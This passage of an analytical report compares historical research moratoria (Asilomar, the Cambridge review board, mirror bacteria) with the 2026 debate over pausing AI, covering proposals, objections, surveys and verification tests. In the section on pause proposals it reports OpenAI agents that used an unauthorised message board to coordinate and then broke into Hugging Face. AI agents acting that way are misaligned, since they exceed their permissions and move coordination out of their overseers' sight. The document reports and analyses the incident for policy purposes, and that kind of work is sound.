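Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had no representative from its Boston chapter at Asilomar. Its members sent an open letter instead, arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, signed it. Participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed the letter. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, thought the meeting also needed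 ecologists.

The organisers had left out subjects as well as people. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch quotes, complained that they had excluded the genetic alteration of people and possible abuses of the research, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends". Berg and Singer reply that this was deliberate, because the organisers had little time and such uses were too speculative to discuss.

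Twenty-five years after the 1975 meeting, a non-scientist who had taken part brought many of its leaders back to ask whether the same outcome would still be possible. In an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, this participant recalls that they agreed the first meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had limited it to safety. That is plausible, since people who disagree about altering human genes can still agree on how to ventilate a laboratory. But a narrow focus on safety can leave out some dangers as well as ethics. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* that people worried almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

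*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' independence at first but bred distrust later. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, give some support to this view, although the warnings would have frightened people no matter who attended the meeting.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second strictest of four containment levels. Some of its own biologists objected. A newspaper story about the plan reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with the university for years. He called public hearings, where he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" (recording transcribed in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976), because most people in the room didn't know the scientists' abbreviations.

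The Cambridge city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to work at the two strictest levels, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the halt by three months and then by another 30 days. It asked for a review board, and James Sullivan, the city manager in 1976, had to choose its members.

Sullivan appointed a panel of local residents, including the city's health commissioner, a former mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun from a local hospital and a member of a neighbourhood committee. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of biologists because he thought it would be extremely difficult to find any without preconceived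 views.

The board also included Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), Krimsky was close to Science for the People, so the board wasn't entirely free of preconceived views. But none of its members was a research scientist with experiments to protect.

Sullivan gave the board the power to hire consultants, ask Harvard and MIT for their safety committees' reports, and examine laboratory designs. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Cambridge Day says they ran the board like a jury and heard arguments from both sides. They wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research would be safe for the city.

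Cambridge Day also says the scientists who favoured the research argued more smoothly. That could have swayed people without training in biology, much as Pipes's team outtalked the CIA's junior analysts. But the board had months to question witnesses and check their claims, and the existing data supported the same side.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH's rules, with some additions. Experiments in P3 laboratories would have to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The board also wanted laboratories to monitor their researchers' health.

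A month later the council adopted almost everything the board had proposed. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a total ban, lost, and then voted with everyone else but filed a statement of opposition. The new law banned experiments that needed the strictest containment and created a five-member city committee to oversee the rest. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also put technicians on the universities' safety committees and required safety training for workers, neither of which the NIH demanded.

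People on both sides respected the process. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", and that Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules for P3 work were strict enough for more dangerous experiments. But David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to MIT that the city had forbidden work the NIH allowed.

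The rules eventually helped the industry. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring cities might still ban the work. Biogen even helped the city revive its law, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978.

### Whether the fears came true

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that researchers had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. If *n* experiments produce no accident, the accident rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*, because a higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no accidents. A million safe experiments therefore suggest a rate below three in a million. The board could not have had evidence that strong in early 1977. Even 300 experiments without an accident would have been compatible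 with a rate of 1%.

The calculation treats all experiments as equally risky, but the early rules banned some of the ones people feared most. It also covers only accidents that somebody noticed and recorded. Even so, the scientists who had seen little danger were right, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978.

The pause was not necessarily a mistake. It delayed certain experiments for about seven months while nobody knew how modified bacteria would behave. The rules that followed were also easy to change. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they included a procedure for amending them as researchers gained experience.

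It is harder to show that Cambridge's citizens improved on the scientists' decision. Laboratories elsewhere that followed only the NIH's rules had no documented disasters either, so Cambridge's extra precautions probably prevented little harm. Unlike the scientists who made the decisions at Asilomar, the board's members had no stake in the research. That made their decision easier for residents to accept, but it didn't make anyone's estimate of the danger more accurate.

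### The scientists who gave up mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. All known organisms make their proteins from "left-handed" building blocks and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

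A few researchers wanted to build a whole mirror cell, and some of them recall starting work on one around 2018 in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. A year later, the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

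Some of these researchers then examined the danger with specialists in immunology, ecology, evolution, plant disease and biosecurity. In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

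They argue that mirror bacteria could find food outside a laboratory, because some nutrients have no handedness and *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that help to trigger an immune response, and they didn't reliably lead to antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror ones, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

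Researchers could design the bacteria to depend on a nutrient that exists only in laboratories, but once someone had built one, others could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Church, one of the 38, thought the debate of the 1970s had ignored this kind of deliberate misuse.

Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling new evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support attempts to create it, and proposed rules against making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions.

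The biologists changed their minds far more than the participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI did. One likely reason is that the outside specialists knew things about immunity and ecology that people who build cells didn't. The biologists also had fairly little to give up, since a working mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and researchers could make the useful molecules in other ways. Selection may explain some of the agreement too, since people who examined the argument and rejected it would not have signed the paper.

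### Objections and policy since 2024

John Glass, one of the 38, has said that almost everyone considers mirror life "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026), who quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult because scientists still have to decide where to draw the line. For example, a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make drugs more cheaply but would also be an important part of a mirror cell. A scientist can therefore oppose mirror life and still object to a rule that stops useful chemistry decades before anyone could build an organism.

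The burden of proof is another difficulty. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", yet they want the ban to last until someone produces reassuring evidence. Researchers can look for some of it by testing how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Strong responses would weaken the case for a ban a good deal, but these experiments couldn't show how a living mirror bacterium would spread in a forest.

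In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar again, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). Two of the 38 authors, writing for Think Global Health, say nearly 100 researchers, funders and policy-makers then joined them in signing a statement against creating mirror life without convincing evidence that it would be safe. As far as they know, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Organisers planned further meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the American National Academies began an independent study.

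Critics also repeated the old complaint about invitations. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, says that some critics applied to attend the 2025 meeting and failed to get in. Their statement cited mirror life as a threat, so the organisers were excluding people who largely agreed with them on that subject.

Binding rules take longer. In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that oversight based on particular organisms and DNA sequences fits artificial cells poorly, and a mirror bacterium would be an extreme example. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which the research organisation RAND published in November, Glickstein (2026) describes policy discussions that are still emerging. The guide is meant to give everyone a shared set of facts. One of its other authors, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the 2024 warning, which makes the guide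 a less independent check on those facts, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Four differences between the cases

| | Asilomar | Cambridge board | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | Berg and his fellow organisers | The city council and city manager | The 38 authors |
| Could critics examine the evidence? | Those with an invitation could | Yes, and the board could ask for more | Yes, in a published report |
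| Did a neutral body decide? | No | Citizens advised and elected councillors decided | Not yet |
| How soon could anyone test the danger? | Within a few years | Within a few years | Parts of it now, but all of it only by creating the organism |

The last difference most affects what a halt can achieve. Recombinant DNA researchers could start with safer experiments and relax the rules as they learned. But the experiment that would settle whether mirror life is dangerous could also cause the catastrophe, so a temporary pause may have no natural end. The dispute over pausing AI raises the same difficulty.

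The people who set the question also determined which critics could be useful. Science for the People had little to offer a meeting about containment levels, but its concern for residents and technicians became central once the city asked about public health. Even the Cambridge board set aside "philosophical issues" as outside its task. The mirror-life paper took up the broader question of whether anyone should do the work at all.

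Evidence was easier to get in all three cases than it would be in a dispute about AI, where companies hold much of it. Biologists published most of what they knew, and the Cambridge board could ask for the plans of a laboratory that hadn't been built yet.

Only Cambridge had anything like a neutral decision-maker, a board of citizens that reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. Its decision is evidence against the fear that ordinary citizens will ban whatever they don't understand, but it comes from only one board, in a university city.

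These two cases were chosen because they are famous and well documented, so they can't show what usually happens. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* also covers halts to fetal research and to genetic changes that children would inherit. A fairer test would include those and the calls to stop that everyone ignored. Nobody knows what would have happened without the 1974 pause, and the outcome of the mirror-life warning may not be clear for decades.

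Both cases also began with respected insiders, who are easier to listen to than hostile critics. Vellucci most resembles the critics alignment researchers find hardest to deal with, but Harvard's scientists had to answer him because his council could shut down their experiments, a power most critics of alignment research don't have.

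## The dispute over pausing AI

AI companies earn billions of dollars from the work that some critics want to halt, whereas the biologists who warned against mirror life had little to lose by stopping. Even so, by December 2026 several of the companies' leaders were asking for a slowdown, and much of the argument was about who should impose it, how far it should go and how to check that rivals were complying.

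The best-known earlier proposal for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time. He argues that researchers couldn't have used the extra months well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act as agents in any significant way. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more about what goes wrong.

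### Proposals for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. They expect any superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, so they think it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese company builds one first.

Katja Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, made an earlier and milder case in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down as impossible or not worth trying, without thinking hard enough to be so sure. She also noticed that people were much more ambitious in their plans for building AI than in their ideas for slowing it.

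Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called in November for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models. During the pause, they would make those models more reliable and help patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to prefer narrow technical rules, but he says the companies blocked them for years.

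Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), he was responding to reports about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week. About 700 of them then took part in the attack.

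These proposals differ in how long they would last. Sanders would never allow superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, to delay it until 2040. The group argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it.

### Coordinated pacing

Amodei wants companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly. He says he came around to this view because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and because the Hugging Face break-in persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thinks spending even one or two extra years on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

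His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

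In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

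Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and that Altman later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), calling it "absurd" for anyone who grasps the stakes to race forward at all costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards.

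In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They asked for the option of slowing down, not for a slowdown. One commenter warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

Some people who want AI to slow down don't want AI companies in charge of the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, and accepts for the sake of argument that his concern is genuine. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everybody slows down together. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it does mean that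 somebody other than the leading companies should set the limits.

### Objections to pausing

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, replied to Sanders by asking, "Pause to do what?" He thinks a pause right now would make an AI takeover more likely. A global pause would be hard to sustain, and computing hardware would keep accumulating during it, so developers could presumably make a sudden leap once it ended. But he would support a later pause to make sure that the AI systems about to start an explosion in capability were well monitored, well aligned and able to align their successors.

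Hendrycks and Amodei have both answered Patel's question by listing work that researchers could do during a pause. The remaining dispute is whether today's models are good enough for that work. An early pause would leave researchers without more capable systems, which they may need to solve alignment. But delaying the pause brings the danger closer, with little benefit if they can already learn most of what they need from current models.

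Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, told the panel where Hendrycks spoke that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He may be exaggerating, because the biggest training runs need large data centres, which are easier to watch than ordinary computers. But his objection becomes stronger as training methods improve, because the same result then takes less computing power and inspectors would have to watch smaller machines to prevent it.

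President Trump refuses to slow down because he thinks China would catch up. China's government also objects to slowing down. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing describes the American companies' appeals as part of a Cold War playbook. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, so the appeals understandably sounded hostile. Still, the two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which suggests that narrower cooperation is possible even while both refuse to slow down.

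### What researchers and the public want

Support for slowing AI down now goes well beyond campaigners. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

That majority includes people who disagree with each other. Amodei would belong to it because he wants to slow down, and Hendrycks because he wants to stop, which Amodei calls undesirable. If 55% of researchers chose one or the other, the share who support a halt could be anywhere from zero to 55%. The figure also depends on who answered. A majority at an AI safety workshop would be unremarkable, but a majority in a random sample of researchers at general conferences would be strong evidence that the field had changed.

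A more useful survey would ask whether researchers support specific policies, given what other countries do. A researcher might support a two-year halt if China joined but oppose it if the United States halted alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in both countries what they think the risks are and which remedies look most promising. It predicts that the answers will conflict at first, but that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent.

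That last expectation is doubtful. Sanders concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that development should stop, Amodei that it should slow down, and LeCun that OpenAI had built bad sandboxes. More incidents of the same kind could give each of them more support for his own position.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of American adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The poll is better evidence that politicians have room to act than of which policy people would choose, because a person can hold all these views without having any opinion on training runs.

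### The charge against alignment research

Critics who want a halt often direct their anger at the people who seem closest to them. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group Pause AI US, called the researcher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic. In Shapira's interview *holly elmore exposes ai doom enablers*, she says that nobody can be serious about safety and work there. What some of Anthropic's own researchers believe strengthens her complaint. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research at the company, said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that present models pose little risk but that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%.

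Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes the charge in the most detail. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers, himself included, helped all three leading companies push towards very capable AI "under the banner of safety".

Much of his case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare them. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. The method also turned raw language models into pleasant assistants. Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued that safety research needed a stronger language model, and led the scaling up to GPT-3. Other researchers justified WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as a way to make AI more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and its launch brought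 many billions of dollars into the field.

Ngo finds the same pattern elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model and then led work on an assistant trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said you needed this kind of training "to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper presented a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic didn't have an assistant to make safer, so it built one.

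Ngo is especially suspicious of a common argument for moving early, which is that if researchers hold back now, unused hardware and ideas will pile up and make later progress more abrupt. He says people used this argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they were working on, while assuming that a shortage of something else would keep progress slow. Patel's warning about hardware accumulating during a pause has the same form, which doesn't refute it but is a reason to ask for numbers.

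Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, has defended that work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo answers with an OpenAI experiment in which people preferred a model trained on human feedback to one more than 100 times its size that had learned only from examples. But as Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out to Ngo, the smaller model had learned to please those particular judges, so the result exaggerates how much human feedback would have mattered to ordinary users, though it probably mattered somewhat.

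Irving's own account is more ambivalent. He says that safety work at AI companies improves safety but also speeds up progress. He thinks the arguments for doing it anyway are often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Amodei's broader defence, which he calls the Race to the Top, is that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races at once, which is a bad bargain for anyone who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

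The history is good evidence that alignment techniques made AI products better, but weaker evidence that this made the world more dangerous, because nobody knows how soon other engineers would have found them. Ngo isn't confident that the acceleration did harm. His stronger complaint is that people in the field seldom challenged convenient arguments or checked them afterwards. He also infers from the similar behavior of all three companies that some of the arguments were insincere, but researchers who knew each other and sincerely shared a mistaken view would have behaved similarly too.

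Researchers who hold back their results can also suffer for it. A commenter under Ngo's post recalls that their research group thought of several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and chose not to publish them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another commenter replied that a few million dollars isn't worth a higher chance of dying. Both may be right, but funders could change the incentives by rewarding researchers who can show privately what they chose not to publish.

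Ngo wants people to state the cruxes behind such decisions publicly, and to admit it when events prove them wrong. Before publishing a new technique, a laboratory could publicly record how likely it thinks a competitor is to use the technique in a product within a year, and what it expects to learn about safety in that year. Outsiders could check both forecasts later. This wouldn't show what would have happened if the laboratory hadn't published, but it would make it harder to keep using the same excuse for years.

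### Questions and methods

"Should we pause AI?" combines several disagreements, and no single method can handle all of them. The table separates four.

| Kind of question | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term facts | Will AI agents be able to take over much of the internet by September 2027? | Scored forecasts |
| Theoretical claims | Would a company gain by racing if its rivals had stopped? | An advocate and a critic |
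| Plans for enforcement | Could a country hide a large training run from inspectors? | Competing teams |
| Differences of value | How much privacy would people give up for a lower risk? | Negotiation |

The example in the first row comes from Amodei, who worried in September 2026 that a swarm might have this ability within six to twelve months. To turn that into a forecast, the two sides would have to agree on a test in a sealed-off copy of a network, so that they wouldn't have to wait for a real attack to find out. They could also forecast how much computing hardware will exist in two years, which bears on Patel's objection, and how many months Chinese models will be behind American ones, which bears on Trump's.

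Forecasts can't settle all of this dispute. Suppose Patel opposes a pause because he thinks it would raise the chance of a serious loss of control by 2030 from 10% to 20%. If no pause happens, nobody can score the 20% forecast. Sceptics and supporters should therefore also make intermediate forecasts that can be scored whether or not there is a pause, such as whether alignment researchers make more progress when a company delays a model for three months.

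### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the race between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither competed. Whether the race fits this description is a theoretical question, and the rules a pause would need depend on the answer. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how good each outcome is for one company.

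| What the company does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 8 | 1 |
| Races, if winning alone is a prize | 9 | 3 |
| Races, if winning alone is dangerous | 6 | 3 |

If winning alone is a prize, the company does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (9 against 8) or races (3 against 1). A promise to hold back is then worth little without penalties, such as the prison sentences that Sanders proposes. If winning alone is dangerous, the company does better by holding back as long as its rival does too (8 against 6), so it only needs enough confidence in the rival. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 8*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing is worth 6*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above 50%.

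John Strand, who owns a security company, described this second situation when he told TechRadar that slowing down only works for people who believe the other side will slow down too. Leaders who fear losing control of AI seem to be in this situation, but a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax is not. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that winning alone has no value.

Researchers have little established theory to settle this. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about what will happen once AI systems start designing better ones, and analyses the choice facing a party whose rival must also decide whether to start that process. This is a good subject for McQueen and Müller's template, in which a critic has to give a good account of a theory before attacking it. An advocate could defend the claim that racing is dangerous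 even for the winner. The critic might object that the winner could stop just short of the danger, and the advocate would then have to explain why the winner couldn't tell where to stop, or revise the theory.

### What proof of verification would change

Enforcement plans may be the most promising place to look for agreement. For example, an advocate and a critic of a pause might both want to make an AI catastrophe as unlikely as possible, but disagree about whether inspectors could verify that everyone had stopped.

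| | Advocate | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 30% | 8% |
| Chance that verification works | 70% | 20% |
| Risk with a pause if verification works | 9% | 4% |
| Risk with a pause if verification fails | 29% | 11.5% |
| Total risk with a pause | 15% | 10% |

The advocate's estimate of the total risk with a pause is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 29, or 15%, which is half the risk without one. The critic's is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 11.5, or 10%, which is higher than the 8% without one. The critic thinks a pause would probably fail because careful developers would stop while reckless ones carried on in secret. The advocate's support for a pause and the critic's opposition are therefore each consistent with their own estimates.

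If someone proved that verification works, the advocate would put the chance that AI kills everyone at 9% with a pause and 30% without one, while the critic would put it at 4% and 8%. Both would then prefer a pause, without either having to persuade the other about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

The critic wouldn't need complete proof that verification works. If *v* is the chance that it does, the critic's estimated risk with a pause is 11.5 − 7.5*v* percent, which falls below 8% once *v* is above about 47%. Clear evidence that verification didn't work would weaken the advocate's case, because the advocate would then be comparing risks of 29% and 30%, and the economic and medical harms of a pause could easily outweigh that one-point difference.

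The organisers of the 2023 collaboration valued answers that would change people's forecasts, but learning whether verification works is valuable because it could change a decision. The critic expects a risk of 8% without a pause. If the critic could learn the answer first, and support a pause only if verification works, the expected risk would be 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 8%, or 7.2%. The critic therefore has a reason to help pay for the test, even while expecting verification to fail.

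### Testing a plan for enforcement

Two competing teams could run such a test. One would design an inspection system using records of chip sales, electricity use and visits to data centres. The other, including people who share Hodak's doubts, would get chips and try to train a model without the inspectors noticing. The teams would agree in advance on what counts as getting caught, and a neutral panel would judge the results.

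If the inspectors caught all 20 attempts, their true success rate would probably be above 86%, because a lower rate would leave less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). That would be encouraging, but governments have more money and better hiding places than volunteers. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests that a slowdown could be harder to agree on than Cold War limits on nuclear weapons were. This kind of test is most useful when the inspectors fail, because it shows that the plan wouldn't work against a government either.

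The teams should also record how much the inspectors had to see. A system that monitors 50 large data centres is much less intrusive than one that reads everybody's files. Hodak's objection rests partly on a prediction that only the second kind would work, and the exercise could test that prediction.

### Differences of value

The rest of Hodak's objection is a value judgment rather than a prediction. Two people could agree that a certain amount of surveillance would reduce the risk from 8% to 4% and still disagree about whether to accept the surveillance. They could also disagree about how much it matters that a pause would delay medical advances. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Bostrom's argument for speed rests on all the people who will die during a delay. Sanders has said less about those people than about everyone a superintelligence might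 kill.

Negotiators can look for terms that give each side what it cares about most, even though more evidence won't settle these disagreements. For example, Hendrycks's exemption for models like AlphaFold would protect some medical research without hindering his aim much. A pause could expire after two years unless legislators renewed it, which would reassure people who fear that emergency powers never end. Supporters might accept that in exchange for stricter inspections. Some positions leave little to trade, though. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to accept one in 2040 in return for better inspections until then.

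The people who stand to lose also need a place in the negotiation. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control. An agreement between laboratories and safety campaigners could easily leave workers out, as the scientists at Asilomar left out the residents of Cambridge.

### The antitrust suit

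American companies face a legal obstacle to doing any of this together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law restricts such agreements because customers usually lose when rivals stop competing.

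Amodei had expected this kind of trouble. He wrote in his essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers may lose, but even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about letting researchers from rival laboratories meet. That would affect an adversarial collaboration or a shared verification exercise as well as an agreement to slow down.

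A government agency or an independent organisation such as METR could reduce the problem by running the exercise itself, dealing with each company separately and publishing the results. The companies would then answer an outsider's questions instead of setting a pace with their competitors. Lawyers would still have to judge whether that was enough. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could start by clarifying whether one laboratory may tell another that a safety test has failed.
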